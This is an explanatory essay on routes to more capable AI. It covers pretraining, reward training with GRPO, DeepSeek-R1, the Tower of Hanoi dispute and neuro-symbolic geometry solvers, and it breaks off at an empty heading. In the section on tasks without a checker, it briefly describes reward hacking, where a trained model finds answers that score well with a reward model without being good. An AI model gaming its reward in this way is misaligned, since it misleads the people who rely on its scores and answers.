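# Reasoning, causality, embodiment and goal formation as routes to more capable AI

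## Four capabilities said to be missing from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and do the range of tasks that people can. Definitions differ mainly on whether these tasks include physical work and how well the system must do each one. Researchers disagree about how close existing systems come to AGI and about what would bring them closer. Some expect current methods to get there with more computation, more data and steady refinement. Others think something is missing, and four candidates recur in their writing: explicit reasoning, a grasp of cause and effect, a body that acts in the physical world, and the ability to set one's own goals.

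### How developers make current models

Most leading general-purpose systems start as a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a very large set of simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

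This stage, called pretraining, matters for more than fluent text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. To compress a large and varied body of text, a network has to learn the regularities that produced it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

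Next, developers show the model examples of instructions and good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training with automatic checks makes models better at working through a problem in a chain of thought, the intermediate text they write before an answer. Finally, developers wrap the model in a harness, software that gives it tools such as a web browser, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds the results back, so that it can work on a task over many turns as an agent. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during use is held in the text it is processing or in notes it has saved.

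### A wet kitchen floor

A household robot that finds water on the kitchen floor needs reasoning to work out what to do and in what order. It should move the extension lead before touching the water, block the doorway so that nobody slips, then fetch the mop. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI that relies on neural networks alone, argues that machines will reason reliably only if they combine such networks with explicit symbols and rules.

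Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causal reasoning, argues that passive observation cannot in general settle questions about causes without a model of what causes what. For example, a puddle from a spilled glass looks like one from a leaking pipe. Drying the floor and checking it ten minutes later can tell them apart, because a leak will wet the floor again and a spill will not. Drying the floor to see what follows is an intervention, a change made from outside the system under study.

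Then the robot has to mop, which means gripping a handle, pressing with the right force, and staying upright on wet tile. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, wants researchers to ground everything an AI system does in perception and action in the world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the related proposal that machines should learn to predict the physical world from video.

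Goal formation in the strong sense means that an agent adopts goals that do not come from its instructions. A household robot told to "keep the kitchen in good order" is only choosing a sensible subgoal when it checks the pipe under the sink. If it checks the pipe without any such instruction, it may have set a goal of its own. Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer are among the researchers who build autotelic agents, which generate, select and practise their own goals, because they think open-ended learning depends on this ability. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) goes further and uses goal formation to distinguish general systems from merely adaptive ones, though this is a definition rather than a finding.

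The four capabilities overlap. To test for a leak, something has to dry the floor and check whether the water returns, so answering a causal question can depend on having a body. But a chatbot without a body could ask the owner to wipe up the water and report back, so the case for embodiment may partly be a case for being able to intervene.

### Behaviour, design and training

Lists of capabilities missing from AI are older than the current models. The best known is in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Lake, Ullman and two other cognitive scientists, written when the impressive neural networks labelled photographs and played Atari games. The paper contrasts pattern recognition, which finds features that predict a label or a score, with model-building, which explains what one sees and supports imagining what could have happened instead. On this account, people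 build models. Infants come with "start-up software" consisting of an intuitive physics, in which objects persist and are solid, and an intuitive psychology, in which other people have goals and beliefs. Learners also build causal models quickly because they recombine parts they already know (compositionality) and because earlier learning makes later learning faster (learning-to-learn).

Lake and colleagues argued that a machine needs the start-up software early, but left open whether it should be innate or learned. Marcus's list, which Brooks reproduces, instead consists of ten modules for engineers to build in, including operations over variables, causality and a way to represent sets, places and paths. Brooks himself set targets by age: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding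 of an eight-year-old.

A complaint that AI "lacks causality" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a capability is missing from behaviour, as when the robot cannot tell leaks from spills in kitchens it has never seen. It can mean that a mechanism is missing from the design, as when the robot's software contains no explicit causal model with variables for the pipe, the glass and the floor. Or it can mean that training experience is missing, as when the robot never practised on leaks and spills with reward for the right diagnosis. People often confuse these, usually by inferring a missing mechanism from a missing behaviour. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It notes that models which predict the next token struggle with abstraction and goal-directed behaviour, and concludes that the limits are architectural, so neither more scale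 nor further training on top of next-token prediction can remove them. The observation may have been fair for the models it considered, but the conclusion needs a separate argument, because poor training would produce the same failures.

The dispute over compositionality shows how this can go wrong. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not be models of the mind, since anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and nothing in a network guarantees that ability. Networks failed such tests for decades, and the natural remedy was to add symbolic machinery. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, instead attribute the failures to training that neither rewarded networks for combining known parts in new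 ways nor let them practise it.

Brenden Lake, the lead author of the 2016 list, and Marco Baroni trained a transformer, the standard design behind language models, on a long series of small puzzles. In each puzzle the network saw a few invented definitions and examples, for example that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B, and then had to produce "skip twice". The meanings changed at random from puzzle to puzzle, so the network had to learn how to combine them rather than memorise them. With no change to the basic architecture, it scored highly on two standard tests of systematic generalisation and matched people on a task that both took.

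Irie and Lake expect such practice to help on problems like those practised and much less on very different ones, and someone usually has to invent the practice problems. The critics were right that networks lacked systematic generalisation, but those who inferred that only built-in symbols could supply it were wrong, at least for these tests.

Lake himself has since softened his view. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks show compositionality, productivity (the ability to handle structures never met before) and useful learning biases comparable to people's on the same tests. Even in text written by GPT-2, a small early language model, about two thirds of sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They still see a gap, because a change of capitalisation or a misspelling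 can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and models read trillions of words where a human learner needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Models trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive. A good part of the 2016 complaint therefore still holds for learning from little experience, but less of it holds for what the finished system can do.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offers a rival to all four proposals in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a wide margin, because the cost of computation falls exponentially. Available computation looks fixed over the life of one research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly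 longer period, vastly more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot.

In each of Sutton's cases, building in human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and then search and learning at scale produced a breakthrough. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later, with self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once looked for edges and cylinders, but deep networks replaced those methods. Sutton expects the pattern to continue because he considers the contents of minds endlessly complex. He argues that engineers should build in only the methods that can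 discover such contents, not their own ideas about space, objects or other agents.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is strong as history, and ignoring it has usually been a mistake. But games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself almost without limit, and there is no such supply of practice for repairing a leaking kitchen. Sutton also concedes that the winning vision networks kept some structure, namely convolution (applying the same filter everywhere in an image) and certain invariances. The lesson is therefore strong evidence against hand-written rules and hand-drawn causal models, but much weaker evidence against giving a system the right kind of experience.

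Sutton's bitter lesson is not simply an argument for making language models bigger, although people often cite it that way. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they use enormous computation but do so by learning from human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He also said that researchers do need sophisticated algorithms, provided these scale with computation, and that prior knowledge and learning conflict only in practice. Talking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called having a goal the essence of intelligence and said that language models have none, since nothing in their training defines a right thing to say. He therefore supports part of the embodiment and goal agendas, although he also wrote the standard argument against building human knowledge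 into AI systems.

Patel objected that models which had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. So his complaint applies more to pretraining than to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which does distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It still applies to a model whose weights never change once it is in use.

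His expectation that the supply of text would hold language models back has not come true so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to size, data and computation, predict diminishing returns. The curve alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra computation and how much from better methods, so it is evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weaker evidence that scale alone explains the gain.

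### Four questions for each ingredient

For each capability, researchers can ask whether it is necessary for general AI, whether it is sufficient, whether it appears anyway as models scale, and whether building it in works better than putting the same resources into scaling. A research agenda can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

It is hard to judge which capabilities general AI needs, because people are the only general intelligence available for study and any human trait can seem essential. Bakshi (2026) offers a usable test in *What General Intelligence Requires*: a property counts only if any general intelligence would need it, so that a system without it could not acquire skills across some substantial class of domains. Which properties pass depends on how general AI is defined. If it must do housework, it trivially needs something like arms. The disputed claim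 is that a system that had never had a body could not properly understand what "slippery" means. Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, settles on 23 constraints, and concludes that neither a single design advance nor scaling alone can produce general AI. His case is mostly argument about what such an intelligence would need, with very little evidence from systems that failed because they lacked a property.

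Hardly anyone explicitly claims that one of these capabilities would be enough for general intelligence, but the question is worth asking because talk of a single missing piece implies that it would be. A Roomba has a body and finds its charger when the battery runs low, and Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, searched through the consequences of moves more deeply than any person could, but neither was on the way to general intelligence.

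Whether a capability appears with scaling depends on what the extra data contain. Irie and Lake point out that internet text is full of worked solutions, especially in teaching material, so a model that gets better at step-by-step reasoning as its training set grows has also had more practice at it. Text also contains many causal explanations and descriptions of physical tasks such as mopping, but it doesn't record how hard a hand pressed on the mop.

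The last question is how much data or computation built-in structure saves. Researchers often find that a model's error follows a power law, E = A·N^(−α), where N is the amount of data or computation. If built-in structure halves A and leaves α unchanged, a plain model can match it by using 2^(1/α) times as much N, which is 16 times for α = 0.25. Because that multiple is fixed, falling costs will eventually make it affordable, as Sutton says. If the structure raises α, the multiple grows with N, so no fixed multiple is enough for the plain model to keep up.

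At least one case looks like that. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, describes work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks have the problem's symmetry built in, so that turning the molecule turns the predicted forces with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the exponent depended on the architecture and that the symmetric networks kept their advantage as scale grew. Symmetry is on Sutton's list of things to leave out, but physics fixes this symmetry exactly, and nobody has an equally exact account of leaks, kitchens or what a robot ought to want. *The Illusion of Replacement* found no comparable measurement for systems that work through language.

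## Reasoning learned from reward

Critics who said that AI lacked explicit reasoning usually wanted engineers to add symbols and rules. Developers instead got a good deal of reasoning by having language models write out their working in ordinary text and rewarding them when the final answer was right. The basic design of the network stayed the same.

### Why written steps help

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. If it answers 47 × 86 immediately, it must produce the first digit of 4,042 after a single pass through the network. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, each line takes only a small calculation, and the network can use the earlier lines as input for the next one. This chain of thought gives the model more computation and a place to store partial results.

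Pretraining also favours small steps. Few documents contain this product, but many contain the steps of some long multiplication, so the model already predicts that kind of line well. In 2022 researchers found that prompting alone could bring out this behaviour. Adding a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step", substantially raised scores on complex problems.

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability a, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it gets all T steps right with probability a^T. At 99% per step, a 200-step solution succeeds about 13% of the time. Long problems therefore require very reliable steps or a model that checks and corrects its work, and prompting does little to improve either.

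### Sampling answers and rewarding the right ones

OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 in 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then described a method that worked. Training starts with a question whose answer a program can check. The model writes several answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The program compares the final result with the known one for a mathematics problem, or runs the code against test cases for a programming problem. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training adjusts the weights to make the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. Nobody shows the model a worked solution or grades its intermediate steps.

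DeepSeek's version of the update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), so called because it scores each answer against the others in its group. For G answers to the same question with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

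More generally, if a share p of the answers is right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used, a right answer gets about +3.87 if it is the only one and about +0.26 if there are fifteen. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns only from questions it can already answer correctly some but not all of the time.

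Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree. Some researchers therefore leave it out, but this also weakens the signal from a rare success among many failures, which may be the most useful signal.

The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises, averaged over questions and answers:

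min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Before the update ρ_i is 1, so the right answer in the example contributes 1.73. If the update makes that answer 20% more probable, it contributes 2.08. The clip function holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2 making the answer even more probable does not increase its contribution. This keeps one lucky answer from changing the model too much in a single update. For wrong answers, there is no further benefit once ρ_i falls below 0.8. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

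*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the ratio token by token (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The standard method gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. Over very many answers, though, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so on balance they gain probability.

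### What DeepSeek found

DeepSeek first tried the method without the usual stage of training the model to imitate human-written answers, on the theory that such examples might limit what it could discover. It applied the method directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce R1-Zero. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and for marking off its working from its answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

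R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. The answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not directly favor length. The model increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers, since score and length both jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

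R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then alternated reward training with imitation of good answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes reasoning as emerging on its own, but it also reports that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It suggests that this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reward training could select the good ones. If so, the model had much of the ability before reward training began.

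### New ability or better use of an old one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that possibility using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with reward-trained versions on several sets of mathematics problems, and made similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images.

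The reward-trained models scored higher than the base models with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

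A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 3% of the time, and after reward training it solves problem A 90% of the time and problem B 0.01% of the time. The average single-attempt score rises from 3% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model has about a 98% chance of solving each problem at least once (1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 0.98), while the trained model almost always solves A and almost never solves B, for an average of about 51%. Training has moved probability towards the kinds of solution that earned rewards and away from the others.

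Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest questions. The base model got 25 grade-school problems right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound chain of thought. In a test on only two problems, it also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could have written them itself. By contrast, a small model distilled from a stronger one, meaning trained on its written reasoning, beat its base at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reward training of the time made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but did not teach it new ones.

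In practice the gain is still large, since a user wants one right answer and may have no way to pick it out of a thousand. The distinction between making a solution possible and making it more likely also matters less as solutions get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 200-step solution about seven times in ten billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 13% of the time. The base model could in principle have produced the solution, but only in the sense that enough random typing would. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this when the number of attempts, k, is enormous, and base their argument on realistic values, up to about a thousand. Their finding is therefore solid for problems short enough for a base model to solve within that many attempts, but is much weaker evidence about longer ones. They left open whether reward training on a larger scale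 would eventually pass the base model, and suggested that training with better exploration, or over many turns with an environment, might.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a later reply, argues that reward training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum normally moves from easier problems to harder ones. There is reason to expect this to help, because under the GRPO formula a model learns nothing from a problem that none of its sampled answers solves, but success on easier problems may bring that problem within reach. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which is closer to Yue's conclusion.

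### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, criticized reasoning models on different grounds. Instead of the usual mathematics tests, which may have leaked into training data, it used puzzles with adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. A simulator checked every move.

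Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write long chains of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" on and DeepSeek-R1, with their ordinary counterparts. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better while writing less. On moderately difficult puzzles the reasoning versions did better, even when both had the same token budget. This partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the same comparison had shown almost no difference on one standard mathematics test. On hard puzzles the accuracy of both versions fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of token budget left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

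In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply whose writing is credited mostly to the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models were scored as failing it. A Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks, and some models broke off their lists with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". When asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen notes that there were few trials. The recursive program is also a textbook exercise, so writing it may depend more on memory than on reasoning.

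Apple's revised version accepts some of this and drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The remaining failures are harder to dismiss. Models began to fail Hanoi at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. They failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

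Much of the "collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi could still come from small slips. A model that makes a mistake on 0.5% of moves would finish a five-disk puzzle about 86% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 28% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time, even though its skill at each move stayed the same. A constant slip rate doesn't explain all the results, however, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 also still collapsed when the Apple group removed random slips by making it always pick its most probable token. The experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably, but they don't show a fundamental barrier, because too little practice could cause the same failures.

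### Standing in 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of the 42 points in 2025, and that in July 2026 a model from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, became the first AI to earn all 42. Huawei's system also scored 100%, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. These results go beyond the AIME scores because Olympiad solutions are full proofs, which cannot be marked just by comparing a final number with an answer key.

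Research problems have no answer key. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades computer scientists looked for a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, that finds it in time proportional to the size of the network. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) gave one in November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. On the same day, 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It implies that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, a polynomial similar to the determinant.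 The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson covers that week's results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

These results settle the practical side of the 2025 dispute, because systems descended from those that struggled with eight-disk puzzles now produce long, original arguments that experts accept. It is still unclear how much of the improvement came from reward training, since developers also improved pretraining and added computation over the same period.

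Models also improved without anyone building in some of the ingredients once thought essential. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* persuaded many readers that self-reference was the key to intelligence. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that nobody had to build it into current models. As a by-product of training, they learned to discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people do.

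### Tasks without a checker

In the same post, Aaronson says that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge". That qualification matters because this method learns from judgments. Anyone can check in ten minutes whether the household robot is right that a puddle comes from a leak. But whether the kitchen is in good order depends on the owner, and there are no test cases for judging a letter of condolence.

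*DeepSeek-R1* identifies hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation as the keys to the method, and gives writing as an example of a task for which a reliable verifier is difficult to build. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people or other models would prefer. If training runs long enough, the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reward training.

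A checker also has to be fast. DeepSeek did little reward training on large software tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 showed no huge improvement over its predecessor on them. A checker that sees only the final answer will reward bad reasoning that happens to get the right result. Yue and colleagues found a few such cases when they checked the reasoning by hand.

DeepSeek tested R1 at each stage of its development, including immediately before and after the stage that rewarded checkable reasoning. These tests give a direct, if dated, measure of how far the gains carry over. They include AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

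| Test | Before reasoning rewards | After reasoning rewards | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% of comparisons won) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (% of comparisons won) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Rewards for right answers raised the AIME score by 15 points. On the open-ended tests, one score rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. The large gains on those tests came later, when DeepSeek trained on general requests with a reward model. DeepSeek built that reward model from the preferences of another of its models, which it had prompted in ArenaHard's own format, so R1 may have learned what this kind of judge prefers as much as how to write a better answer.

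Developers can widen the set of checkable tasks. Proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a formal proof, so they can grade a whole argument instead of only its last line. Some researchers also have models set and check their own training tasks. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) instead proposes reward training on mathematics problems without known answers, using the format and length of a solution as stand-ins for correctness. Neither signal carries information about the mathematics, so the approach can only work by drawing out what the base model already knows, the effect Yue and colleagues described.

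The successes of 2026 are weak evidence about tasks such as writing a policy memo or giving advice, where competent judges often disagree about whether the result is right. The clearest measurements of how reasoning rewards affect this kind of work still come from R1, a model from early 2025. The Olympiad solutions and the spanning-tree proof took reasoning well beyond matching a known answer, but competent judges will agree on whether they are correct, because Olympiad graders follow a marking scheme and experts can check the proof line by line.

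## Reasoning with symbols: search, programs and proof checkers

Reward training improved the reasoning that models write in ordinary text. Marcus and others who favour hybrid designs also want exact symbols, with rules that apply to a symbol whatever it stands for. Ordinary computer programs already work this way. When models wrote Lawsen a program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they left all 32,767 moves to a computer, which carries out such steps without error.

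### The argument for symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the argument its classic form in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They held that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. In a symbol system, "dogs chase cats" is three symbols in three positions, and swapping the outer two gives "cats chase dogs" without any new machinery. Rules of inference also work on positions, so the rule that derives "A" from "A and B" applies to any two statements. A network, by contrast, could have a single unit for the whole thought "dogs chase cats" and none for "cats chase dogs".

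One objection is that someone could build a network whose thoughts have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would merely implement a symbol system, as transistors implement a program, and that the symbols would still explain the ability. Their position is hard to refute with examples of what networks can do, because any success can count as implementation. But symbols alone don't guarantee the ability either. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "dogs chase cats" but forbids "cats chase dogs", so a symbol system also needs the right rules, and something has to explain where those come from.

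*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples such as 1010 → 1010. Every example is even, so the last digit is always 0. The network then copies new even numbers correctly but typically turns 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110. Training adjusts the weight on a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it. Because the last input is always 0, its weights never change, and the last output learns to give 0 whatever the other digits are. The program f(x) = x avoids this because x covers every digit alike. A network that applies the same weights at every position also avoids it, with much less built-in structure than symbols.

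Marcus's programme has four parts: a hybrid architecture that joins networks to operations on symbols, a large store of prior knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), machinery for reasoning over that knowledge, and cognitive models, meaning internal records of particular people and things that the system keeps up to date. GPT-2's errors illustrate why he thought cognitive models were necessary. When a prompt said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". It also gave seventeen as the total for six frogs, less two, plus three. Marcus predicted that systems without structured internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". This was wrong as a prediction about behaviour, since current language models handle such questions easily and nobody built cognitive models into them. The networks may have learned something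 that does the same job, but Marcus proposed that engineers would have to supply it.

### A language model proposes, an engine deduces

AlphaGeometry is a neuro-symbolic system from Google DeepMind that combines a language model with a deduction engine. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains it with an example like proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

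The engine goes first, applying geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" until nothing new follows. It also does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. For instance, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it derives a + c = 2b = 2d, so b = d. The engine gets stuck on the triangle, so the language model proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then runs again with BD = DC and AB = AC. The two halves of the triangle share the side AD, so they are congruent and the angles match. On harder problems, the engine and the language model alternate for up to 16 rounds, keeping up to 512 partial constructions at a time.

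The language model suggests points to add to a figure, because the engine can only draw consequences from the points it has and there is no limit to the points one might add. To train the model without human proofs, Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random figures, had the engine deduce everything it could about each, and traced every conclusion back to the premises it needed. In about 9 million of the 100 million distinct theorems this produced, the proof relied on a point that was not used to construct the objects in the conclusion. These theorems served as examples of useful points to add.

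Trinh and colleagues tested several systems on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads.

| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

On these figures the language model accounts for 11 of the 25 solutions, but later work suggests that it contributed less than that. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used an older algebraic technique, which treats a figure as a set of polynomial equations, to reach 21 solutions without a neural network. Adding the technique to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports 25 solutions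 from an engine that added points at random, and 28 with better rules for choosing them. The comparison is rough because these are different programs and the test has only 30 problems. Still, it suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's success came from a fast engine and a large number of extra points, and less from learning which points to add.

The deduction engine also limits which problems a system can solve. The original system's language could express only 66% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry2, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025), raised that to 88%, and with a stronger language model and better search it raised the share solved from 54% to 84%. InternGeometry, a language-model agent described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity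 Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), then solved 44 of 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% of AlphaGeometry2's data. Most of the problems it missed involve calculations that its deduction engine cannot express, so a better network would not help with them.

### Searching for proofs that Lean accepts

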